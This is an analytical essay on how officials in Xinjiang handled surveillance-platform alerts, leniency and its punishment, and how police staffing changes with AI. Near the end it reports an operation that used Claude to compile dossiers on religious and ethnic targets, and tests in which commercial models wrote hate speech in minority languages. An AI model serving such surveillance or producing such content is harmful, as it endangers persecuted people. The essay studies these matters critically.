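The translation contains some errors. It lists Kashgar twice among the pending cases, but the second figure, 825, must belong to Kizilsu, because otherwise Kashgar would have more outcomes than people. Except for Kashgar's, the prefecture figures for surveillance are too garbled to use. The four prefecture figures for people flagged add up to 24,612, which is 200 more than the stated total. If those four figures are right, 619 people have no stated outcome, rather than 419. If the mistake is in the figure for Aksu or Kizilsu, that prefecture's detention rate was six or seven percentage points higher than in the table. These errors don't change the overall picture much.

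In Kashgar, the three outcomes (education, surveillance and pending) add up to 16,354, the number of people flagged there, so it seems that nobody had been cleared of suspicion by the end of the week. This is very hard to reconcile with the idea that officials were there to catch false alarms. If the authorities had judged even half the alerts mistaken, they should have cleared thousands of people.

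The differences between prefectures suggest that local officials had some discretion. Hotan accounted for 77 percent of the criminal detentions, while Kashgar, with five times as many people flagged, listed none. Kashgar seems likely to have sent people to the camps first and looked for crimes later, though the platform may have happened to find all the serious suspects elsewhere. Officials apparently had more freedom to choose the kind of detention than to leave someone alone.

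### The cases still pending

The Irish Times' *China Cables* concluded from the same bulletin that officials judged that almost everyone flagged deserved detention or internment. That slightly overstates it, since officials had detained only about two-thirds of them by the end of the week. But in most of the pending cases, officials had not decided to spare the person.

The Party command listed six reasons for the difficulties. Some people had moved away, and some had died but other people were still using their documents. Some phones were registered in the wrong name, some people had borrowed identity cards, and some could not be identified. The sixth reason was that public officials and university students were "difficult to handle". Only this last reason sounds like reluctance to detain someone the authorities had found.

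The command complained of "mediocre handling" by the officials doing the checks and told local leaders to supervise the work personally. It wanted a search for anyone whose whereabouts were unknown, with authorities in both the old and new places of residence looking for people who had moved. In a handwritten note on the bulletin, Zhu asked the prefectures to intensify their examinations.

The bulletin does contain one way to clear somebody. A public official who turned out to have no problem had to settle the matter with their employer and sign a written guarantee. Students were to get "criticism and education guidance", with legal action only if the check found problems. The bulletin has no similar provision for farmers or shopkeepers. The command gave local officials detailed instructions on almost everything else, including what to do about people who had died, so it may not have simply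 assumed they would know what to do with an innocent farmer.

### Why the totals cannot show how anyone decided

Detention totals alone don't show whether officials judged each case individually. Two counties could each receive 1,000 names, detain 870 people and put 130 under watch, even if they decided in different ways. Officials in one county might visit every family before deciding each case, while those in the other visit nobody, detain everyone with two or more suspicious "tags" in the system and watch the rest.

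The second county is plausible. The Party command told the prefectures to choose a measure according to the type and weight of a person's tags, with harsher treatment for extra tags. An official following that instruction would mostly be applying someone else's scale. But the bulletin also called for officials to enter homes and "investigate thoroughly", and a conscientious official might have learned something that changed the result.

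The speed of the campaign doesn't show whether officials really investigated the cases either. Officials in the four prefectures decided about 2,700 cases a day, which sounds too fast for a real investigation, but there were enough cadres on home visits to knock on every door. The totals don't show what the cadres asked or whether the answers made any difference.

The Chinese government calls the documents fakes, and its embassy in London told The Guardian that no such documents or orders existed. But ICIJ had linguists and James Mulvenon check the documents, and Mulvenon found that they matched every classified Chinese template he had seen. The small arithmetic errors are weak evidence either way, since a real clerk or a translator could have made them.

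### Three days to clear 40,557 people

Four days after Bulletin No. 14, the same command sent out a list of people who used the file-sharing app Zapya. According to Bulletin No. 20 (2017), 40,557 of the 1.87 million users also belonged to suspect groups and had "many harmful tags". The detailed annex covered these people, about 2 percent of the users, so the software had already filtered out most users before any official went to check.

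Officials then had to investigate people one by one and report within three days. If they found evidence of terrorism, they had to secure it and take legal action. If they could not rule out suspicion "at the moment", they had to send the person to concentrated training for further screening.

The three-day deadline made this default much harsher. Kashgar alone had 15,635 names on the list, or more than 5,200 a day. Clearing someone took more work and more confidence than detaining them. An official who ran out of time on a difficult case had not eliminated the suspicion, so the safe choice was detention.

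An earlier order, Bulletin No. 9 (2017), was even more one-sided. It identified 4,122 people who had repeatedly opened and closed phone accounts, at least three times with the same identity card. It called for a review of each case, but the only results it explicitly demanded within three days were detentions. A supervisor reading a county's report would have seen how many people the county had detained, but not whether the others had been cleared or had not been checked.

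### Who had the last word in Ili

By 2018, at least one part of Xinjiang had put the final decision well out of reach of the officials at the door. The evidence comes from a hundred-day plan by the Party committee of Qiaolaketiereke (2018), a town in Tekes County in Ili prefecture. The plan describes a procedure called "two down, two up":

1. The regional IJOP sends a task to the prefecture, which passes it through the county and the town to the village.
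2. Village officials visit the home, ask around and report what they find. The town, the county and the prefecture each assess the report before it goes back to the regional platform.
3. The platform combines the report with its existing data, proposes the final treatment and sends an order down.
4. Local officials carry out the order and report that they have done so.

Village staff had "read-only" access to the relevant information and could not change the tasks. The town could assign tasks and monitor progress, but could not change the questions or the villagers' findings. The system recorded everything each user did.

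On paper, a village official who thought an alert was wrong could therefore say so in the report, which three levels of government would read. But the official could not end the case. It isn't clear how much human judgement went into the final order, since "the platform" may have included staff who reviewed the results. By contrast, ASPI found that neighbourhood committees in Urumqi had the main say over re-education. The two places may have worked differently, or the region may have centralised the decision over time.

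Another passage in the same plan leaves even less room for disagreement, ordering local officials to "unconditionally" take in anyone the regional platform has sent them. Taken literally, this would make the four-step procedure pointless. The passage makes more sense if it refers to the orders in the third step, after the check, but a nervous village official might not have read it that way.

The plan acknowledged mistakes and told officials to correct wrongful arrests and wrongful releases from before 16 November 2017. People caught in connection with a case would be detained and screened for between ten days and a month, and those with no problems were to go free. Anyone with a problem they had "not explained clearly" would stay for education.

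### Adding people whom the software missed

Officials in Ili had more freedom to detain people than to spare them. In a speech to a police video conference on 13 June 2018, the local police chief, Gao Qi, said the prefecture had screened 420,000 people born since 1980. Nearly 80,000 had at least two tags. The police had passed 28,000 names to local forces, so someone had already cut the list by about two-thirds. Gao complained that even if they detained all 28,000, plenty of young people would still be outside.

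The speech, preserved in a transcript that Gao had not checked, was about a case in Kizilsu. Inspectors on a random visit had met a young man whose parents were in custody, his mother for wearing religious dress. He stared at the officers' guns and asked the interpreter why his father had to be sentenced. The prefecture's Party secretary had him detained, and by nine the next morning officials had picked up another 27 people across the prefecture. Xinjiang's leaders circulated the case as a lesson, and Gao gave his forces two days to find similar people.

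The official in that detention acted without an alert, after looking at a young man and deciding he was dangerous. A defender of human control might want to protect this kind of judgement, but here it made the system harsher. Human discretion is a check on coercion only if officials can use it to be more lenient as well as more severe.

Gao did allow some dissent. He called it extreme that local officials had been forcing people to change their names and had detained some who refused. He told police chiefs to speak up when they saw a problem, and compared this to cutting the bad spot out of an apple before the whole box rots. But he was passing on criticisms that a regional vice-chairman had made in a speech four days earlier, and objecting to forced name changes was presumably much safer after that speech than before it.

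### What officials accepted as grounds for detention

Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) shows the decisions about individuals more clearly. It analyses a leaked spreadsheet from Aksu prefecture, "List of IJOP Trainees", which names more than 2,000 people whom the authorities detained between mid-2016 and late 2018. The IJOP had apparently flagged them, and officials then evaluated them and sent them to the camps.

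Radio Free Asia obtained the list from an anonymous source. Human Rights Watch showed it to Uyghurs abroad, who recognised 18 of their immediate relatives. Two of nearly 200 identity numbers matched entries on a court blacklist, and a foreign phone number in the file belonged to a detainee's sister.

That detainee, whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T, was on the list for "links to sensitive countries". She had received four calls from the foreign number in March 2017, and the file recorded their length to the second. The police asked about her sister when they interrogated her, so they knew who was calling. The human check had worked, in that the police had identified the suspicious number as a relative's, but the authorities detained her anyway.

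Other entries give equally weak reasons. One woman had been to Kashgar once and stayed a night in Hotan, both in 2013. One man had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s, and another had not paid rent on his land. One person had lost an identity card that a stranger then used, and others were "generally untrustworthy" or had been born after 1980. In about 10 percent of cases the stated reason was terrorism or extremism, but around four-fifths of those people were listed because of a relative. None of them was accused of carrying out or planning violence.

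Wording from the bulletins also appears in the list, which records that officials sent one man to a camp because they could not eliminate their suspicion and needed to question him further. This is some evidence that local officials applied the rule on doubtful cases.

Everyone on the list was detained, so it doesn't show how many people the officials let go. For every woman detained like Ms. T, the police may have accepted the explanations of several others. The entries are better evidence of how little it took to be detained. Ms. T was detained even though the caller was her sister, and it is hard to think of a stronger reason an official could have given for overriding the alert.

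Under China's constitution, a prosecutor or a court must approve every arrest. Human Rights Watch found no sign that either had a role in these detentions. Local administrators, including the police, decided by themselves.

Officials had another chance to disagree when they reviewed people already in the camps. A second leaked file, the Karakax List from around June 2019, contains assessments of whether detainees should stay. According to ICIJ's *New leak shows how China targets Uighurs in Xinjiang*, village work teams compiled much of the information. The researcher Adrian Zenz said the file gave some support to China's claim that many detainees had left the camps, but he said they were "released into unfreedom", such as forced labour and continued monitoring. Ms. T seems to have had a similar experience, as her sister heard that she was working in a factory and could go home only at weekends.

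### Coaching people through the questions

The best evidence that officials overrode alerts is a mid-2019 Human Rights Watch interview with an official who had carried out IJOP tasks. The official said that when the system was new, the village committee and the police would detain anyone visiting officials marked as suspicious, but that later the visiting officials rarely marked anyone.

They did this by asking leading questions. If the system had lost track of a man, they went to his home and suggested that he had been working in the fields for the past few days and hadn't gone anywhere. If he agreed, they entered that in the app and reported that everything was fine. The official said they handled all the other checks the same way.

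The official gave two possible reasons, conscience and exhaustion, and did not seem sure which mattered more. There were too many tasks to do properly, and by then everyone wanted to leave. The motive matters for the argument because an exhausted official will take whichever answer closes the case fastest. In June 2017 that could be detention, and a year or two later it was apparently a made-up alibi.

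The app would have recorded these visits as successful checks, so even the full IJOP database would not show whether an official had investigated an alert and found it false or had dismissed it without a real investigation. A high clearance rate might therefore just reflect tired officials telling people what to say, even though it would look like good evidence for the technical view or for a deliberate check.

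This account comes from one official, who has a reason to emphasise their own mercy. The same official said that, for a period, local quotas led them to arrest drunkards, street fighters and lazy people at random and accuse them of extremism.

### Wang Yongzhi

The most drastic known case of disobedience involved a county leader, Wang Yongzhi, rather than an official on a home visit. *Absolutely No Mercy* (Ramzy and Buckley, 2019) tells his story from the Xinjiang Papers, mainly using an 11-page report on the Party's internal investigation and a 15-page confession that Wang may have signed under duress.

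Wang, who was Han Chinese, had grown up in southern Xinjiang and spent his career there. The Party put him in charge of Yarkand, a county of 900,000 people, nearly all Uyghur, soon after an attack there in 2014. The government said militants had killed 37 people and security forces had shot dead 59 attackers. Wang strengthened security but also tried to develop the economy and relax religious policy. He said there was nothing wrong with having a Quran at home and encouraged officials to read it.

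When the mass detentions began, he went along with them. He built two large detention facilities and put 20,000 people in them. He more than doubled security spending in 2017, to 1.37 billion yuan (about $180 million), and at a rally he urged Party members to wipe out terrorists "root and branch".

According to the confession, he privately expected the policy to deepen resentment between ethnic groups and perhaps cause the violence it was supposed to prevent. He also worried that he would miss a promotion, because he could not meet the Party's targets for reducing poverty with so many working-age people in camps. He called his superiors' aims "overly ambitious and unrealistic".

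He then quietly ordered the release of more than 7,000 detainees, over a third of those he had locked up. He disappeared from public view after September 2017. About six months later the Party announced that it was investigating him for gravely disobeying the central leadership's strategy for Xinjiang, and the authorities later prosecuted him.

In public, they portrayed him as corrupt. The internal report also accused him of taking bribes, paying superiors for promotions, and moving 1,500 families into unheated flats in midwinter to meet his poverty targets. Some of these charges may well be true. But the public never heard about the releases, which the internal report covered, condemning him for refusing "to round up everyone who should be rounded up". The Party had this report and the confession read aloud to officials across Xinjiang.

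Wang's case fits the prediction that leaders punish leniency. In the published account of the files, nobody he released went on to attack anyone, so he was punished for the disobedience itself rather than for a mistake that had come to light. The Party hid the case from the public but broadcast it to officials, which suggests that the punishment was meant as a warning to them. When the story came out in 2019, people in China posted tributes to him online, according to Quartz's *China sees online tributes to official who freed Uyghurs in Xinjiang*, so the leadership probably had good reason to keep it quiet.

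Wang's case is weaker evidence about alerts. He freed people who were already in camps, and the published account doesn't include how many of them the IJOP had flagged or whether anyone reviewed their cases individually. He was also a county leader, with a power to empty part of a camp that no village official had. Still, it was fairly obvious to village officials from his case that leniency could be punished.

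### Other officials punished for leniency

Gu Wensheng, the Han leader of another southern county, also went to jail, for trying to slow the detentions and protect Uyghur officials. Ramzy and Buckley also report that in 2017 the Party opened more than 12,000 investigations into members in Xinjiang over the "fight against separatism", more than 20 times as many as the year before. Some of those cases may not have involved leniency, but secret teams were searching the region for officials who weren't doing enough.

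Even a very high detention rate may not have protected officials from dismissal. In August 2017 the Party dismissed Zhang Jinbiao, the Party secretary of Hotan prefecture. DW's *Chinese official accused of failing to fight extremism* (2017) reports that failing to fight extremism was one of the accusations against him. Six weeks earlier, Hotan had detained or interned 99 percent of the flagged people whose cases it had decided. The accusation may have concerned something else, or an earlier period. But other prefecture leaders could see both the bulletin and the dismissal, and they were unlikely to conclude that they should clear more people.

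A more recent case is harder to interpret. In July 2023, prosecutors in Xinjiang said that Li Fang, a former deputy police chief of an Urumqi district, faced prosecution on suspicion of releasing one or more detainees without authorisation. Caixin's *Police Official to Be Charged for Freeing Detainees Without Authorization* (2023) reports the case alongside a national rise in investigations of crimes by judicial staff, from 871 in 2019 to more than 2,250 in 2021. Nothing links Li's case to the IJOP. Police anywhere might release a prisoner for a bribe, and most governments would prosecute them.

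All these cases involve officials who were caught. Those who coached villagers through their answers, or who persuaded a superior to drop a case, would not appear in the disciplinary records. So although the punishments are good evidence of what the leadership would not tolerate, they are a poor guide to how often officials did it.

### Disagreement in the rest of China

No known document like Bulletin No. 14 covers Shanghai or any other city outside Xinjiang, so override rates can't be compared. But the penalties seem to differ. In the Henan health code case, after the public found out, the Party punished officials for restricting people too much, as the blame view predicts. That kind of punishment gives a cautious official elsewhere in China a reason to hesitate that an official in Xinjiang did not have.

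Some alerts are also much easier to dismiss than others. When the police test a registered drug user who has checked into a hotel, a negative result gives the officer a reason to let the person go that any superior will accept. Officials in Xinjiang had no such test for whether someone was trustworthy. Having a test may matter as much as the officer's formal powers, because clearing somebody is far less risky with a documented result to justify it.

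The police tenders in Shanghai leave officers some room to disagree openly. Officers could send a case back or give a written reason for keeping a high-risk former prisoner off the stricter list. But an officer who disputes an alert still has the task on their screen, and it would be quicker to record that a phone call had revealed nothing unusual.

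## Whether police and grid workers are being replaced

Job advertisements and police posts offer another way to tell the four explanations apart. They are easier to count than officials' private decisions about alerts, which leave little public evidence. If the state uses people only because software cannot do the work, it should need fewer of them as software improves. If people serve a political purpose, it should keep some even where a machine could do the job.

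How many human enforcers China should keep depends on why it keeps them. One officer at a screen could approve a thousand alerts or take the blame for them, so even a steep fall in numbers would be consistent with either purpose. It would be harder to reconcile with the idea that the state uses alerts to test officials' loyalty, because the state learns nothing about the loyalty of people it has replaced with machines.

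Better technology can also create work. In a hypothetical district, systems send 10,000 alerts a month, and each alert needs a one-hour visit. If each officer has 150 hours a month for visits, the district needs 67 officers. New software then settles half of all alerts without a visit, but new cameras triple the number of alerts. Officers must now make 15,000 visits a month, so the district needs 100 officers. A growing police force therefore doesn't prove that the technology has failed or that leaders want people for political reasons. Looking at which jobs disappear is more useful than looking at the size of the force.

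### Police hiring in the 2010s

The best statistical evidence comes from *AI-tocracy*, a study by the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) of whether facial recognition and authoritarian rule strengthen each other in China. They searched nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for suppliers on a list of 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial-recognition AI. This gave them 28,023 public-security contracts, whose buyers included police departments, border units, political and legal affairs commissions and "smart city" offices. They matched the contracts, by prefecture and quarter, to 9,267 episodes of unrest from a database of events extracted from news reports.

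Local governments bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much something typically varies), AI purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Something else, such as fast economic growth, might have caused both, so the economists repeated the test using only the unrest predicted by the weather, such as thunder on a day when people were protesting elsewhere in China. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

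The AI also seemed to reduce unrest. Weather that usually brings people onto the streets had about a quarter less effect on unrest in prefectures with one standard deviation more AI. The reduction was about half where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone made no detectable difference. Accounting for past police hiring barely changed the results, so hiring probably doesn't explain them.

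The finding about staff takes up one paragraph of the paper. A year after buying AI, police hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. The sizes are in an online appendix:

| Outcome one year later | Effect of one standard deviation more AI contracts | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of new police hires | −0.072 standard deviations, or about 6 people | 0.039 standard deviations |
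| Desk jobs as a share of new hires | 4.4 to 4.7 percentage points higher | 2.0 percentage points |

The average prefecture hired about 59 police a year, so six fewer is a drop of roughly 10 percent. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 13 fewer hires to practically no change, and it is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. The result for desk jobs is more certain.

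A rough calculation from the two results suggests that the whole reduction in police hiring came from outdoor work, such as street patrols. On average, about 44 percent of recruits had desk jobs, which would be 26 of the 59, leaving 33 for outdoor work. With more AI, there would be 53 recruits, with 26 still in desk jobs and 27 working outside. Beraja and colleagues suggest that AI can replace patrol officers but that the police still need people to analyse its output.

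This is what the technical explanation predicts. If leaders had wanted officers on patrol mainly to test them or to approve what the cameras did, they would have had no reason to hire fewer once the cameras worked. But patrolling a street is mostly watching, and the study doesn't separate patrolling from following up alerts, so the police could have cut patrols while making just as many home visits.

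### What the hiring figures leave out

The study counted new recruits, not the total number of police, and a force can grow while its hiring slows. Its figures come from a private company's job listings, which probably miss a lot of police hiring. An average of 59 recruits in each of the study's 344 prefectures comes to about 20,000 a year, or 1 percent of a force of 2 million. If 3 percent of officers left each year, the police would need 60,000 recruits just to stay the same size. The figures also leave out grid workers and the cadres who visit homes.

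The economists also did not use the weather to test the effect on hiring, although they did for AI purchases. They compared each prefecture with itself over time and accounted for local government revenue, but a police bureau that spent heavily on cameras may have had less money for salaries. Hiring would then fall even if the cameras saved no work.

The definition of an AI contract is loose too. The economists chose contracts by supplier and included hardware makers such as Hikvision, so some contracts may have been for equipment without much AI. The main analysis also left out contracts signed by provincial governments. In Xinjiang, these made up almost 40 percent of public-security AI contracts, so the study is least informative about the region with the most intensive policing. The contract data end in 2019, so the study doesn't cover language models.

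### Mass recruitment in Xinjiang

Xinjiang hired large numbers of police while it was buying surveillance technology. Chen Quanguo became the region's Party secretary in August 2016, the same month police began posting procurement notices for the IJOP. In his first year, the region advertised 100,680 security jobs, compared with 64,505 in the previous ten years. These figures come from Zenz's 2018 testimony to the US Congress, *China's Repression and Internment of Uyghurs*, which includes research with the political scientist James Leibold.

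About 86 percent of the jobs were for auxiliary police. Most of these recruits were to work from "convenience police stations", small street posts each used to monitor a fixed zone. Chen had introduced the posts in Tibet in 2011, and by March 2017 Xinjiang had around 7,300 of them. The centres of Kashgar and Urumqi had one every 300 to 500 metres. The auxiliaries patrolled, often in 24-hour shifts, and staffed the new checkpoints, where they checked identity cards and searched phones.

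Other provinces were also hiring auxiliaries, but on a much smaller scale:

| Region | Auxiliary police jobs advertised, January to September 2017 | Jobs per 100,000 residents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Xinjiang | 69,667 | 300.8 |
| Fujian | 2,705 | 7.5 |
| Guangdong | 8,005 | 7.4 |
| Zhejiang | 1,732 | 3.5 |

The comparison is rough because local governments publish such adverts in many different places, but missing adverts are unlikely to explain a fortyfold gap. The coastal provinces also had plenty of surveillance technology. Xinjiang differed from them in its campaign to check on millions of people in person.

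Many of the advertised jobs were not filled. *Chen Quanguo*, a 2017 Jamestown Foundation article by Zenz and Leibold, reported that some recruitment rounds that year filled only 38 to 41 percent of posts. Across 21 rounds in 2016 and 2017, the average was 70 percent. If that rate held for all 100,680 jobs, the region hired about 70,000 people in a year, still more than three times the annual hiring that Beraja and colleagues' data imply for the whole country.

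### Why the region needed so many people

China has kept human enforcers partly because the technology could not do much alone. Zenz and Leibold thought officials overstated what digital policing could do and that surveillance still depended on mass recruitment. In 2016, Urumqi had more than 160,000 security cameras and 1,000 people to monitor them around the clock. With three shifts a day, each person on duty would have had about 480 cameras to watch. An estimated 86,000 people worked in grid management in the city, or about 14 for each of its 6,281 grids.

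The IJOP's alerts then added to the work, as the new cameras did in the imaginary district. So the recruitment drive is compatible with the technical explanation, even though hiring fell elsewhere.

Zenz and Leibold (2019) argue in *Securitizing Xinjiang* that police employment was itself a way to keep the region stable, a purpose not among the four explanations. Auxiliary jobs usually required only a middle or high school education, and by 2017 they paid an average of about 4,700 yuan a month, 13 percent less than the average wage in public institutions and larger private companies. Those companies had added only 38,000 jobs between 2014 and 2015. The recruits included many Uyghurs from poor rural areas, the group the authorities considered most dangerous. The state was paying them to watch other Uyghurs and giving them an income they could lose if they opposed it.

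Hiring police provides jobs, which cameras cannot do, however accurate they become. If employment was an important aim, Xinjiang could keep auxiliaries on the payroll long after it stopped needing them at checkpoints. It is hard to tell how important that aim was, because the authorities would have needed people to staff 7,300 police posts anyway. The region also struggled to fill the jobs in 2017, which suggests it wanted more police than there were people looking for this kind of work.

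### Fewer checkpoints, but not necessarily fewer enforcers

The authorities have since removed many of the checkpoints and police posts in Xinjiang, along with most of the razor wire around public buildings, an Associated Press reporter wrote in October 2021 after two trips to the region. In Global Voices' *How China is trying to turn Xinjiang from concentration camp into tourist paradise* (2024), a visitor describes a similar change. In 2019, the police would not let the visitor out of the railway station in Yarkand. In 2023, they registered the visitor on arrival, but the checkpoints between cities and the face scanners in parks and markets were gone.

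Darren Byler, who studies surveillance at Simon Fraser University in Canada, told Li (2025), in *Xi celebrates in Xinjiang amid surveillance and repression*, that checkpoint surveillance had become less intrusive while facial and number-plate recognition were still running. A camera can read a number plate without stopping the car, so the police no longer need someone at the barrier just to find out who is passing, but this doesn't necessarily mean that software has replaced the people there.

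The changes in 2021 don't fit this account perfectly, because the Associated Press reporter found that many of the surveillance cameras had gone too. Xinjiang also had other reasons to remove the checkpoints. They had nearly doubled travel times, according to the Jamestown Foundation, and businesses had to pay for their own guards and scanners. The region now wants tourists, and had 302 million visits in 2024, according to official figures. By the time the checkpoints went, the authorities had also locked up hundreds of thousands of the people they were looking for.

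People also carried out surveillance away from the checkpoints. A bicycle seller started to call the police after learning that the reporter was a foreigner. In one village, a Han cadre interrupted an interview and told residents to say they didn't know anything. A cashier chatted with the reporter about poor sales. The men following the reporter then visited the cashier, who ran out of the shop when the reporter came back.

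Roadside identity checks, which take little judgement, have declined, while cadres who knew the families in a village were still noticing and stopping conversations in 2021. This pattern fits the technical explanation, but it also fits a government that wants its control to be less visible to tourists. The closure of a police post doesn't show what happened to its staff, and Zenz and Leibold's counts stop in 2017. The auxiliaries may have lost their jobs, moved to less visible work or joined the regular police.

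### The missing headcounts

National figures are no better, since no known national count of police, auxiliaries or grid workers covers 2025 or 2026. The Ministry of Public Security's staff grew from 1.6 million in 2002 to 2 million in 2011, according to Zenz and Leibold. In 2024, Minxin Pei still used a figure of about 2 million for uniformed police. Either the uniformed force had stopped growing, perhaps because the police were hiring cheaper auxiliaries, or Pei's figure was out of date.

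The latest broad figures on grid workers are still Pei's, which cover five provinces in 2020. Even a newer total would be hard to interpret because of the relabelling of existing staff.

Grid workers also cost little to employ, and one worker can mediate a quarrel, report a broken street lamp and find out who has moved into a flat. A machine that did only one of these jobs would have to be very cheap to be worth buying. AI models that sort reports and assign tasks do replace work in the control room, but grid workers still make the visits.

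### Robots on patrol

Police forces have begun to use robots for some outdoor work. *AI-empowered safety* describes a squad in the city of Wuxi that includes traffic robots, robot dogs and delivery vehicles. The traffic robots watch junctions and warn riders who aren't wearing a helmet or are carrying too many passengers. Officers don't have to approve each warning, so the robots are making a decision, though a very minor one. Only an officer can stop a rider who ignores the warning.

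The Wuxi police say they have developed more than 20 types of robot dog for jobs such as disposing of explosives, carrying supplies and guiding crowds. *AI-empowered safety* quotes Hua Shuhui, the head of the force's big data division, who says the dogs can enter dangerous places instead of officers. Guiding crowds comes closest to using force, since it can involve blocking someone's way. But the dogs work alongside officers, who remain responsible for the operation. Officers would also make the decisions remotely on the force's planned residential patrols.

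The clearest official interest in replacing patrols comes from the police technology conference in Beijing in 2025. Wang reports that a researcher from the Ministry of Public Security said robots could reduce the need for officers to patrol the streets if the robots learned to look for things like protest banners. Such robots would take over the job of spotting banners, but someone at the police station would still decide whether to respond, and officers would still have to remove the banner and detain whoever was holding it.

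The ban on arrests by police robots could be a deliberate limit on automated coercion, or it could just reflect the risk of letting today's machines grab people. The ban can't be used to tell which explanation is right until robots can detain people safely. If the police keep it then, even though lifting it would reduce the work officers have to do, that would be good evidence that they want a human to make the arrest.

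### Sensors for suspects and for officers

Companies are also selling machines for use after an arrest. Zhang (2026), in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*, reports from a police equipment fair in Beijing in June, where exhibitors said their devices could assess a suspect's health, mental state and level of risk. They also promised that the devices would reduce the number of staff a police force needs, at a time when there are too few frontline officers.

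A camera from the company Tiandy measures heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen and blood flow in up to six people who stand in front of it for about ten seconds. Abnormal readings appear in yellow or red. Tiandy says the results are more than 90 percent accurate and recommends putting four cameras in the room where detainees wait for interrogation, which would cover 24 people.

The camera could save guards some work, since they might otherwise have to watch those people for signs of a medical emergency. It is much less useful for deciding guilt, because a detainee's heart may race from guilt, illness or fear of the police, and an interrogator still has to work out which. By this stage, officers have also already used force to take the person into custody.

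The same camera also monitors the police, and can warn when officers leave a detainee unattended or when only one officer is present at an interrogation. Enforcing a two-officer rule makes it harder for a station to cut staff from interrogations. Wang reports that a representative of the speech recognition company iFlytek similarly suggested that its software could check for police misconduct.

These products give some support to the view that AI disciplines officials, but they check whether officers follow procedure, which is very different from testing their loyalty. The reported shortage of officers also makes the staffing test harder to interpret. If a device does the work of an officer whom the police could not recruit, it replaces labour without reducing the number of police. The political explanations also predict that police numbers will stay the same, but in this case the reason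 would be purely practical.

### The Ethnic Unity Law

A new law could add work faster than machines reduce it. The Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress, which took effect in the summer of 2026, makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching. It also forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity in their children, and it is written to apply even to foreigners abroad. Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, a prize-winning essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk, that enforcing such broad rules takes so much labour that only AI can realistically supply it.

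Xinjiang supports this argument to some extent. The authorities sent more than a million officials across a region of about 23 million people, roughly one for every 23 residents. Doing the same across China would take about 60 million officials. The law will matter most where ethnic minorities live, so the government would not need that many, but no government could sustain such an effort across several regions for long.

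AI could help most with online content. Article 31 of the law includes a duty to delete and report material that undermines ethnic unity, and software can delete a post without sending anyone to the author's home. But Lopez and Ottinger think current systems can't do all that the law requires, even online. The commercial models they tested would still write hate speech in minority languages such as Kazakh and Mongolian. If a model cannot recognise hate speech well enough to refuse to write it, it may not be reliable at finding it either. The police may have better models, however.

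Homes are much harder to monitor. A model can read what a parent posts but can't hear what the parent says at dinner unless the family is near a device the state can listen through. Otherwise, the authorities would depend on teachers, neighbours or visiting officials to report it. Article 52 makes local governments and state bodies responsible for improving alert systems and dealing with the risks they identify, and doesn't mention AI. Under the law as written, then, people decide how to respond to an alert, and if a case ends in detention, the police use any force involved.

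The state won't necessarily employ fewer people just because it needs more labour than people can supply. Local governments that buy AI to search for violations could find that they have more cases to follow up. Whether they hire people for that work will depend on how many violations they choose to pursue. They could also fine or warn a few families and rely on the rest to be careful.

### The work at the desk

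Language models may reduce the work of analysts before that of people who visit homes. The American AI company Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had stopped a suspected Chinese intelligence operation from using its model, Claude. According to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's findings, the operators used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026 to write dossiers, investigative "clue reports" and daily summaries about targets including Catholic cardinals in Asia, Tibetan organisations and followers of Falun Gong. They collected people's dates of birth, immigration dates and social media accounts, as well as floor plans of religious buildings.

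Human Rights in China concludes that AI can reduce the time and resources analysts need to compile such files. The operators still chose the targets and decided what to do with the results. Many of the targets were abroad, where Chinese police cannot easily visit them, so the case shows little about enforcement inside China.

The hiring pattern of the 2010s may not last. When prefectures bought facial recognition, they shifted their hiring towards desk jobs because people had to interpret the output. A language model can now do part of that interpretation, so some police intelligence posts look easier to automate than the job of a grid worker who has to persuade a tenant to open the door.
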